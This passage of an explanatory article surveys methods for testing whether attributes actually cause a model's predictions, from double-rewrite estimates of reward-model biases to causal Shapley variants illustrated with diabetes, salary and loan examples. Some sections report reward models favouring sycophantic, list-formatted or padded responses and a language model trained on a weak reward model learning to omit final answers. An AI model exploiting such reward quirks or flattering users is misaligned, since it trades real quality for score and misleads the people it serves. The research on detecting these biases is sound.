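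Suppose a reward model gives one point for a positive review and takes off two points for typos, which occur in 10% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones. Positive reviews then average 0.8 and negative ones −1.2. The naive difference between these averages is 2, twice the real effect of sentiment. If the reward model ignored sentiment and only penalized typos, the naive difference would still be 1.

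Reber and colleagues aim instead for the average treatment effect, a term from medical trials:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right].$$

$Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same response with and without the attribute, identical in every other respect. The difference in their scores, averaged over many responses, is the causal contribution to the prediction, here for an attribute of the text instead of a single input. Separate averages cover the responses that had the attribute to begin with and those that lacked it. These two averages can differ, because making a helpful response unhelpful may lower its score by more than making an unhelpful one helpful would raise it.

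### Rewriting each response twice

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so the test needs a second version with the attribute changed. Reber and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write it, with an instruction to change only that attribute. GPT-4o made other changes too, and it nearly always corrected typos. A comparison between an original and its rewrite therefore includes the effect of better spelling.

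Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original attribute, and then to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have been through GPT-4o, so both have clean spelling. If $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, the difference for a response that originally had the attribute is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big),$$

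and for a response that lacked it,

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big).$$

The average of $\delta$ over all the responses is the estimate. In the invented example, with a rewriter that fixes every typo, the average rewards are:

| | Positive originals | Negative originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Rewrite with the opposite sentiment | 0 | 1 |
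| Rewrite of the rewrite | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of sentiment, original against rewrite | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Effect of sentiment, rewrite against rewrite | 1 | 1 |

Comparing originals with rewrites gives an average of 1.5, while comparing rewrites with rewrites gives the correct answer, 1. The errors in the fourth row have opposite signs because the corrected text is the negative version in one column and the positive version in the other. If typos were equally common in both groups, these errors would cancel and a single rewrite would give the right average. A single rewrite gives the wrong average when typos are correlated with the attribute.

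Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite: GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review negative as when it makes one positive. The other is that these changes add to the reward separately, so that

$$R = A(w, z) + B(\xi),$$

where $z$ stands for the aspects of the text that rewriting leaves alone, such as its topic, and $\xi$ for those it may alter, such as spelling. The difference between the two rewrites is then $A(1, z) - A(0, z)$ plus a difference between two values of $B$. Since both values of $\xi$ come from the same rewriter, the $B$ terms cancel on average.

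If only the additivity assumption fails, the result is still a real effect, but only for the kind of text the rewriter produces. For example, a reward model's score might depend on tone only in well-spelled reviews. The problem is more serious when the rewriter's unintended changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter told to lengthen an answer will often add facts, and when told to shorten one it will remove some, so the estimate combines the effects of length and information. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute. "Longer" could mean padding or extra detail, and these may have different effects.

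Comparing two rewrites could also help when the responses come from the reward model's own training data. If the reward model has memorised which responses people preferred, it may score an original higher or lower than any rewrite of it. Neither rewrite was in the training data, so memorisation is less likely to distort the comparison.

### Tests with a known answer

The true effect of an attribute such as helpfulness on a reward model is unknown, so Reber and colleagues checked the method on an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see" and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began "It was great to see" and also got −5.6. Comparing the original with the first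 rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect.

Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the proportion of misspelled words increased. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which outputs the probability that a review is positive. That probability shouldn't depend much on the review's length. They selected about 9,000 reviews in different ways, raising the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowering the share of negative reviews that were long to match. As the correlation between length and sentiment grew, the naive estimate of the effect of length rose steeply. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards,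 while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

These tests support the method where the true effect is about zero. The typo test also favours the method, since GPT-4o corrects spelling whichever way it rewrites. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness, which should raise the reward. As the researchers made helpful responses increasingly complex, the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant, whereas the naive estimate grew. This result is weaker evidence, because the double-rewrite estimate could be wrong by the same amount each time.

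On several leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Long responses probably score well largely because they tend to be better in other ways. NCSOFT had released a reward model designed to correct several suspected biases of an earlier one, including a preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimates, the new model reduced the preference for length less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

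### What people prefer on the same pairs

A reward model isn't necessarily at fault for rewarding an attribute, because people may like it too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested the preferences of both models and people. They used double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) or vagueness, with 100 questions for each attribute. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges chose between the two versions. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

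The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. For a single model tested on 100 pairs, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it would be only weak evidence of a preference for length. The result for length is consistent with the small length effects that Reber and colleagues found.

Averaged over all five attributes, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Lists had by far the stronger effect of the two attributes above, but the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of list pairs, because people also liked lists. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

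The average effect of sycophancy isn't enough to show that reward models and people make the same choices. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen by coin toss.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data of the four reward models. Where only one of two responses had list formatting, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. Where only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. People were less favourable to jargon in the controlled pairs, where they compared two versions of the same answer. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany expertise, which people value. If so, an importance ranking computed from the training data would credit the jargon rather than the expertise.

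On the controlled pairs, the correlation between the attributes and preference averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The paper describes the attributes as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's. This understates the problem because the signs are opposite. On average, people slightly disliked the attributes that the reward model favoured.

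The imbalance in the training data is a plausible source of the models' preferences, but the study doesn't establish that, which would require training a model on data without the imbalance. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned the reward models on extra examples in which the rejected response had the unwanted attribute. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 points for vagueness. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured more than people did before the fine-tuning.

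### Explanations that predict but fail the test

A list of attributes chosen in advance can omit some that a reward model responds to. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the attributes instead. The language model receives a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one scored higher, then suggests reasons for the difference, such as that the higher-scoring response "directly answers the question before providing additional context."

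They then test each reason in two ways. An editor adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. To measure prediction separately, another language model reads the explanation and the two responses, shown in random order, and picks the response that fits the explanation better. The table gives the results for GPT-4o's explanations, with 300 pairs of responses and three explanations per pair.

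| Reward model | Picks out the higher-scoring response | Passes the add test | Passes the remove test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 79.2% | 49.8% | 44.3% | 35.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 48.8% | 46.9% | 38.1% |

An explanation can therefore point to the right response about three quarters of the time and still describe something that doesn't raise the score when an editor adds it. He and colleagues also trained their own explainer on the results of such tests. Its explanations picked out the higher-scoring response 82% to 92% of the time, but only 38% to 48% of them passed both tests.

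Passing only one test is weak evidence for an explanation. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, half of all explanations would pass the add test, and a quarter would pass both. Editing may also improve a text's style and so raise its reward, whether or not the explanation is correct. Every explanation would then pass the add test, but the remove test would be harder to pass. Requiring an explanation to pass both tests guards against this, for much the same reason that double rewriting does.

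A failed test can also have more than one cause. Explanations from an older method, which selects from a fixed list of attributes, passed each test only 25% to 30% of the time, well below the rate for random changes. Many of them probably didn't fit the responses at all, so the editor had nothing suitable to add or remove. This may also partly explain the low pass rates for GPT-4o.

He and colleagues checked the edits by having two language models rate those for 50 pairs from 1 to 10 on whether they made the intended change and little else. The average ratings were above 9, but one of the raters was the same model that had made the edits. Such ratings can also miss unintended changes, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The explanation being tested was that the reward model gives higher rewards to answers that ask the user which type of wave they mean. Adding that question to a poor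 answer raised the reward by 2.5, but the editing model had also deleted an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. Removing the request for clarification from the better answer lowered the reward by only 0.3. The explanation passes both tests, but much of the 2.5 gain may come from the deletion.

### Editing the final answer

In mathematics, changing only the final answer can change the most important attribute of a response, its correctness. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced only the final answer, putting a wrong answer in correct solutions and the right answer in incorrect ones. They used 100 pairs in each direction from each of seven problem sets.

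The paper compares four reward models: a standard one, GoalRM, InfoRM, and CausalRM, which the paper introduces. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier attempts to make a reward model's internal representation more useful or less cluttered. CausalRM splits the representation into two parts, computes the score from one, and trains the other to carry no information about preferences. The first column below averages the paper's accuracy figures for the same seven problem sets.

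| Reward model | Scores a correct solution above an incorrect one | Score falls when the answer becomes wrong | Score rises when the answer becomes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.7% | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| GoalRM | 78.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| InfoRM | 77.8% | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 81.1% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

All four recognise correct solutions about equally well, but they respond very differently to the answer itself. InfoRM's score moved in the expected direction in well under half of the cases, probably because it often didn't move at all. InfoRM must therefore rely mostly on other signs of a good solution.

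This affected the results when the researchers used the reward models to train a language model. Before training, the language model got 66.9% of the final answers right on two of the problem sets. It got 48.0% right after training with InfoRM and 74.0% after training with CausalRM. The language model trained with InfoRM often left out the final answer, which is consistent with a reward model whose scores depend little on that answer. InfoRM's accuracy on pairs of solutions did not reveal this problem.

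The edited solutions are somewhat unnatural, because the working leads to one answer and the last line gives another. A reward model that responded only to whether the two agree would lower its score when an editor spoiled a correct solution, and might well also lower it when the editor attached the right answer to faulty working. The standard model's score rose in 63.7% of the latter cases, so it can't be responding only to consistency. Testing both kinds of edit is therefore more informative than testing just one.

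Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM is less sensitive to length, but here they sorted existing correct solutions by length rather than changing the length of any solution. The average rewards varied much less with length for CausalRM than for the other models. This is the naive comparison again, because longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

Their test of flattering phrases does change the responses. They added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones, which made it a proxy for quality. They then trained the reward models on these data and tested them on pairs where the phrase was added regardless of quality. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on the unaltered data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. Because the researchers had added the proxy themselves, they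 knew that any reliance on it was a mistake.

### Reading a quantity inside the model

Researchers sometimes look for the causes of a network's output in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to that output. They may find a strongly active feature, or train a small model, called a probe, to read some quantity from the activations. Either finding shows that the information is present in the activations. As with a feature that predicts repayment, researchers still have to show that changing it would change the output.

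The last step in a standard reward model is usually a weighted sum of activations. Suppose one of these activations encodes the response's length and has a weight of 0, while another encodes its correctness and has a weight of 1. A probe could read the length perfectly, and the length activation could be very large, but changing it would not change the reward.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reading a language model's activations with changing them as the model moved through a small maze. The model reasons in writing and then goes left, right, up or down. A probe on its activations near the end of the reasoning predicted how decided the model was between the four moves with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning.

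The researchers then tried to make the model choose a particular move by adding a pattern associated with that move to the same activations. This worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of equal size. Replacing the whole set of activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. Adding a sentence that said the model's second choice was correct switched its preferred move in 62.5% of cases when it was nearly certain of its first choice, and in every case when its certainty was below 70%. Adding a neutral sentence switched it in 9.6% of cases.

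The comparison is imperfect because the probe measured how decided the model was, while the edits were meant to change which move it chose. Okcu and colleagues also note that their failed edits don't prove the model doesn't use the information, since other edits might work. Still, the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to what their edits could control.

### Putting a ranking to the test

Someone who has ranked the attributes of responses by how well they predict a reward can test the ranking by rewriting the responses. This is fairly inexpensive, as Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Most of the work is making sure that each rewrite changes the intended attribute and little else.

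An analyst should first read a sample of the rewrites. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to. Some attributes also don't apply to every text. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and two rewrites turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square." An analyst should leave such cases out, since the reward for an odd sentence reveals little about ordinary ones. For the same reason, a rewrite shouldn't contradict itself, as one did when GPT-4o called a film the best ever but kept the review's rating of 2.

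Reading the rewrites won't reveal small, systematic changes. The analyst can find these by measuring the other attributes, such as length and the number of typos, before and after each rewrite. The analyst can also compare the rewards of the originals with those of the second rewrites, which should be about the same if nothing else has changed. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift when they did this for sentiment. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, pools rewrites in both directions to estimate the changes common to all rewriting, and keeps these separate from the attributes it is trying to correct.

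A control edit shows how much a model's output changes after an edit that shouldn't matter. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses one to study systems that look up documents, rewrite them and pass them to a model that answers questions. To measure how much it helps to have the answer in the rewritten text, the researchers masked the answer and recorded the drop in performance. They then masked a random stretch of the same length and subtracted the second drop from the first, to separate the effect of losing the answer from the effect of having a gap in the text.

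For a reward model, a rewrite that changes only the first letter of a response can serve as a control. If it appears to affect the score, the analyst should distrust effects of a similar size for other attributes. The analyst can also try a change that ought to matter, such as correcting a wrong final answer. If the test detects no effect there, it may be too weak to detect anything.

Effects also need a common scale before anyone can rank them. Reber and colleagues divide each effect by the spread of the rewards. The ranking still depends on how large a change the rewriter makes. Doubling a response's length may have more effect than adding one list but less than turning the whole response into lists. Counting how often a change reverses the reward model's choice between two responses can also help. *DynaCF* (2026) does this by rewriting surface features of the preferred response, such as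 formatting or tone, and leaving the rejected response unchanged. Its formula counts every pair in which the rejected response wins after the rewrite, including pairs the model already ranked that way, so an analyst who wants to count reversals should first exclude those pairs. The formula also gives a score of zero to any pair for which no valid rewrite exists, which would make an untested attribute look harmless in a ranking.

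The analyst can compare the two rankings to find attributes whose positions differ. If an attribute predicts the reward well but has almost no effect when a rewriter changes it, it is probably a proxy for something else in the text. Length seems to be largely a proxy of this kind. Removing such an attribute from responses would not lower their scores much, and penalising it in training might do harm.

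The reverse case, a low-ranked feature with a large effect on the reward, is easier to overlook. If very few responses in the data contain a phrase, it explains little of the variation in reward and ranks near the bottom, even if adding it raises the reward a great deal. The low rank is correct for those data, but a language model trained to maximise the reward can start using the phrase in every response, and the phrase will then matter far more than its rank suggested.

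## What more is needed for a claim about causes in the world

Rewriting a response can show that an attribute changes a reward model's score, and editing one field of a form can show that the field changes a bank's prediction. Neither test involves the outcome the model is meant to predict. An input can have a very large and justified effect on the prediction without having any effect on that outcome.

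### Breakfast and a diabetes test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient whose doctor measures her blood glucose to find out whether she has diabetes. The doctor told her not to eat breakfast, but she did. Her reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in her breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 if she has diabetes and 0 if she doesn't, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this simplified world, 15% of patients have diabetes, and what they eat for breakfast has nothing to do with it.

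By Bayes' theorem, the best possible prediction from her glucose and her breakfast is

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = 0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3).$$

Suppose her reading is 130. After 20 grams of carbohydrate, a healthy patient would have a reading of about 93 and a diabetic one about 133, so the probability that she has diabetes is 99.4%. After 110 grams, the expected readings are 129 and 169, and the probability is 0.009%.

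Changing the breakfast field from 20 to 110 therefore takes the prediction from near certainty to almost zero. This use of breakfast is correct, because a large meal explains a high reading that would otherwise point to diabetes. But breakfast does not prevent diabetes, because in the equation diabetes affects glucose but has no causes itself.

If the patient had really eaten 90 grams more, her glucose would also have been 36 points higher, so $G - 0.4C$ would have been the same and the model would still have predicted 99.4%. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) distinguishes this kind of change from changing one input alone. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one input varies and the others keep their recorded values. In a total dependence plot, the other features change as they would in the world. For breakfast, the partial dependence plot would slope steeply downwards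 and the total dependence plot would be flat.

### Confounders, mediators, colliders and suppressors

Whether editing an input imitates a change in the world depends on how the features and the outcome affect one another. Researchers draw these relationships as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

A **confounder** is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. For example, a settled life may affect both phone years and repayment, creating a misleading association between them. This association disappears if the analyst compares only people whose lives are equally settled.

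A **mediator** is a variable on the causal path from a feature to the outcome. If income affects savings and savings affect repayment, then savings are a mediator, and holding them fixed leaves out the part of income's effect that passes through them.

A **collider** is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and holding it fixed creates an association between its causes. Glucose is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes affect it. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated among patients in general, but among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes.

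Colliders can distort a dataset even if they aren't among the features. A bank knows the repayment history only of people it lent to. Suppose its loan officers approve applicants who have a high income or seem reliable in an interview. Approved applicants with low incomes will then mostly be the ones who seemed reliable, so in the bank's data a low income will seem to hurt repayment less than it does.

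A **suppressor** is a feature that improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Breakfast is a suppressor because it doesn't predict diabetes on its own but accounts for some of the variation in glucose. Older definitions conflict, so Martin and Haufe use the graph to define a suppressor as a feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider. Here the collider is glucose, because breakfast and diabetes both have arrows pointing to it.

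*FADO* includes simulations of five small graphs, with 50 datasets for each. The table gives the average real effect of raising a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, and the feature's SHAP score in a boosted-tree model. The two columns are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Graph | Feature scored | Real effect | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
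| The feature causes the outcome | The cause | 1.33 | 0.52 |
| A recorded confounder causes both | The confounded feature | 0 | 0.07 |
| A first feature causes a second, which causes the outcome | The first feature | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| The same chain | The mediator | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| The outcome causes the feature | The consequence | 0 | 0.52 |
| The outcome and another feature cause a third | The collider | 0 | 0.53 |

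SHAP handled the confounded feature well because the confounder was in the model. But it gave the same score to a cause of the outcome and a consequence of the outcome, and it scored the first feature in the chain hardly higher than the feature with no effect.

### When editing an input does recover a real effect

Suppose a company wants to know whether degrees raise its employees' salaries. Age affects both education and salary, and education affects salary partly by leading to more senior jobs. Half the staff are young and half are older. Young employees earn £25,000 without a degree and £30,000 with one, while older employees earn £35,000 and £40,000. Because 60% of the young employees but only 20% of the older ones have degrees, graduates earn only about £800 more than non-graduates on average, even though they earn £5,000 more within each age group.

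To remove the influence of age, the analyst averages over the ages in the whole company instead of the ages of graduates and non-graduates separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_a P(a)\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, A = a].$$

With a model that predicts salary from age and education, an analyst can set the degree field to "yes" for every employee, average the predictions, and repeat this with "no". The averages are 35 with a degree and 30 without. Zhao and Hastie (2019) observed in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that this calculation, which produces a partial dependence plot, has exactly the same formula as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment.

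The formula gives the real effect only under the **back-door condition**. The feature must not affect any of the other inputs, and those inputs must block every back-door path, which is a path between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature. Holding age fixed blocks the path through age. If ambition also affects both education and salary and nobody has recorded it, the path through ambition stays open and the formula gives the wrong answer. Adding seniority to the model would also break the condition, because education affects seniority, and the comparison would leave out whatever graduates gain by promotion.

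Zhao and Hastie say a causal reading requires a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw the causal graph, and a suitable plot. The data must also include people with and without degrees at every age, or the model will have to extrapolate.

The condition applies to one feature at a time, which is a serious problem for a ranking. The model with age and education gives the full effect of education but not of age, because education is partly an effect of age. An analyst who wants the full effect of each of ten features may need ten different models.

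Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask for less knowledge than a full graph. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in every row, hold the other inputs fixed and average the change in the model's output. They prove that a feature with a non-zero average is a direct cause of the outcome if all of the following hold:

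- No feature is a consequence of the outcome.
- The data include every variable in the system.
- The model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly.
- The data show every dependence that the graph implies, with no effects that happen to cancel.

The analyst needs to know which features come before the outcome, but not how the features affect one another. The tradeoff is that the result covers only direct causes. Income would score zero if it affected the outcome only through savings and savings were in the model. A zero is also weaker evidence against a direct effect than the theorem implies, because a direct cause that raises the outcome in some rows and lowers it in others can have an average of zero.

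The diabetes model fails the first requirement because glucose is a consequence of the disease. The loan model fails the second if nobody has recorded how settled applicants' lives are. Cheng and colleagues extend the theorem to hidden causes that have a stand-in among the features, counting the stand-ins as correct answers. That is reasonable for judging whether a model relies on sensible information, but it would also count phone years as a cause of repayment.

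In the simulations with no hidden variables, the features with non-zero averages matched the direct causes at a rate of 93% or more. With six hidden direct causes that had no stand-ins, the rate fell to about 70%. The rate appears to be the share of direct causes that the method found, so it wouldn't fall if the method also picked out features that aren't causes.

Another test used simulated insurance claims with known causes. A logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of damage to the customer's car with 98.6% accuracy. In the regression, the six inputs with the largest average importance scores all described direct causes. In the forest, two inputs describing the severity of the accident, which is not a direct cause in this simulation, ranked fourth and fifth. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a model's highest-scoring inputs are direct causes.

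### Adding a causal graph to Shapley values

Several methods combine Shapley values with knowledge of how the features affect one another. **Causal Shapley values**, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Causal Shapley Values*, still explain the model's output. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

where the intervention acts on the real features, so that setting one also changes the features it affects. The marginal version leaves the other inputs as they are.

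Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Suppose the model adds 100 rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 11°C, and the temperature is 13°C on both a winter day and an autumn day. Marginal Shapley values give temperature +200 and season 0 on both days. If winter days average 5°C and autumn days 14°C, causal Shapley values give season −300 and temperature +500 on the winter day, and season +150 and temperature +50 on the autumn day. Causal Shapley values credit the season because it affects temperature. They would give it no credit if the two were correlated only because of a common cause, whereas conditional Shapley values would give it the same credit in either case.

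The method requires at least a partial causal ordering of the features. Heskes and colleagues worked out the scores for four small graphs and illustrated the method on real data, but neither exercise can show, or was designed to show, that the scores match effects on a real outcome. The *FADO* researchers compared scores with effects on the outcome in simulated data and found a correlation between 0.52 and 0.77, even though they supplied the true causal model.

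**do-SHAP** replaces the model's output with the real outcome:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S = s)].$$

Under do-Shapley, a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, directly or indirectly, gets a score of zero. Jung and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, but it could require a separate formula for every set of features. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) instead train one simulation of the whole system, based on a causal graph the analyst specifies, and then set variables in it. This is valid if the graph is right and if the data and the graph together determine each effect, which is still possible with some hidden confounders.

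Parafita and colleagues tested the copies on 30 simulated datasets, using a fitted model's output as the outcome. Flexible copies came close to the true scores, linear ones did worse, and marginal SHAP gave clearly different answers. All the copies had the correct graph, so the tests show how well the method estimates effects when the analyst already knows that graph. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to wrong arrows in the graph. In the *FADO* comparison, which also supplied the true causal model, do-SHAP scores correlated with the true effects at 0.94 to 0.98.

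**cc-Shapley**, the method of Martin and Haufe, treats the feature it is scoring differently from the others. It observes that feature and intervenes on the rest:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

The analyst never conditions on a collider, so no false association arises. The method needs a known causal graph with no hidden confounders, and its scores no longer add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

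The table shows each method's result, calculated from the equation above, for the patient with a glucose reading of 130 and a breakfast of 110 grams. The model's prediction for her is 0.15 below the average.

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, marginal | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| SHAP, conditional | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Causal Shapley values | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| do-SHAP | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.06 |
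| Real effect on diabetes | 0 | 0 |

Only do-SHAP's scores match the real effects, but they are useless for diagnosis because the blood test gets a score of zero. cc-Shapley gives breakfast a score of zero and glucose a negative score, since a glucose reading of 130 is normal after such a meal. The cc-Shapley scores show which features carry information about the disease once false associations are removed, but not what a doctor could change to prevent it.

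Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. When a second feature was a collider, adding it to the analysis often changed the first feature's coefficient a great deal. When they intervened on the second feature, the coefficient stayed the same. In a simulated diabetes dataset with blood sugar and body mass index, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed this. On real measurements of proteins in cells, cc-Shapley brought the scores closer to those of each protein on its own, but they had no independent measure of the correct scores.

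*FADO* doesn't require the user to supply a graph. The researchers trained its neural network on 11 families of simulated causal systems, and they assume that a new dataset resembles one of these families. If several causal systems fit the data equally well, the network's output is roughly an average over them, weighted by how common each was in training.

On new simulated systems, *FADO*'s estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects in some nonlinear families and 0.83 with hidden confounders. The correlation was 0.79 in linear systems with normally distributed noise, where data alone can't determine which of two variables causes the other. SHAP's correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. But *FADO*'s stated uncertainty is unreliable. In one hard family, its 95% intervals contained the true effect for only 25% of the real causes.

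The researchers also ran *FADO* on 124 randomised trials and compared its estimate of the treatment's effect with the difference in average outcome between the treated and untreated groups. The correlation was 0.85. This is weak evidence of how well *FADO* deals with confounders, because randomisation had already removed any confounding of the treatment. An analyst who knew which column was the treatment could also have calculated the difference directly. In a marketing experiment to which the researchers had added a noisy copy of the outcome as a feature, *FADO* estimated a large effect for that copy and an effect of about zero for the e-mail that customers had received, so an analyst should remove such columns before running it.

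### Ranking the evidence for a real-world effect

**Randomised experiments** are the strongest evidence, because when a lottery sets a feature's values, the feature's association with an outcome matches its effect on that outcome. The bank could offer a random half of 10,000 new borrowers a small payment to keep their phone numbers. If the offer led them to keep their numbers half a year longer on average, and the model's weight of 2 were a real effect, they should repay about one percentage point more than the other half. With a standard deviation in repayment of about 15 points, the experiment would measure the difference to within about 0.6 points. The result could still be misleading if the payment itself helped people to repay.

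Randomising some of the features doesn't make a ranking of all of them causal. *FADO* uses data from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which experimenters set every light source and filter at random. The feature with the highest SHAP score was a passive sensor that only responded to the same settings as the outcome did.

In a **natural experiment**, some event changes the feature for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a phone company closed and its customers had to take new numbers, the bank could compare their later repayments with those of similar borrowers who used other phone companies. The comparison works only if the closure affected repayment through the change of number alone. It would fail if the company had mostly served a town where a factory closed in the same month.

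**Adjustment with a defended graph** uses ordinary records and the back-door formula. "Defended" means that the analyst can give a reason for each arrow and, more importantly, for each missing arrow, since leaving one out amounts to claiming that there is no direct effect. The weak point is usually an unrecorded confounder, and a sensitivity analysis calculates how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In a linear model,

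$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{real effect} + \gamma\delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the hidden variable's effect on the outcome and $\delta$ is how much the hidden variable rises with each unit of the feature when the other inputs are fixed. Imagine a score for how settled a borrower's life is. If one point on the score raised repayment by 10 points, and the score were 0.2 points higher for each extra phone year, the product would be 2 and the whole weight of phone years would be spurious. The bank can then ask whether a hidden variable of that strength is plausible, for instance by comparing it with recorded variables such as time in the same job.

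**Stability across environments** is weaker evidence. If a feature is a direct cause and the model includes the other direct causes, its relationship with the outcome should often be similar in different regions and years. A relationship that disappears in a new region is a reason to doubt that the feature is a direct cause, but one that persists may only mean that the confounder is present everywhere. Stability is more informative if something has disturbed the feature's usual causes, such as a new law that made it easy for everyone to keep their phone number when changing company.

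This order assumes that each study is done well. A small trial that loses half its participants can be worse evidence than a careful natural experiment.

### Importance and causation in heart failure

Hou, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction*, asked whether the features that matter most to a model are also the strongest causes. They used 33 variables, mostly blood tests, from the records of 7,333 men, 4,799 of whom had heart failure. They ranked the variables by importance in a boosted-tree model, then ran two causal discovery methods, which try to infer from the data which variables affect which. NOTEARS-MLP fits neural networks, and DirectLiNGAM assumes linear effects.

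When NOTEARS-MLP was used to estimate causal strength, the importance ranks had a correlation of 0.89 with the strength of 12 supposed causes of heart failure and 0.90 with the strength of 11 supposed effects. Hou and colleagues conclude that importance is closely related to causal strength but doesn't distinguish causes from effects. Even if NOTEARS-MLP had identified the causes and effects correctly, a doctor could not use the importance ranking to choose what to treat.

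There are good reasons to doubt the arrows. The discovery methods require a continuous outcome, so Hou and colleagues replaced each diagnosis with the probability of heart failure that a neural network had calculated from the same variables. By construction, those variables cause the probability and cannot be effects of it, so an arrow from the probability to a blood test must misdescribe the data the methods received. The high correlations may arise largely because two models trained on the same patients rely on the same variables.

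Hou and colleagues also dropped every patient whom the network had misclassified. Whether the network classifies a patient correctly depends on both the blood tests and the diagnosis, so dropping these patients selects on a collider. It removes the men who had heart failure but normal-looking results, and makes the variables appear more closely tied to the disease than they are.

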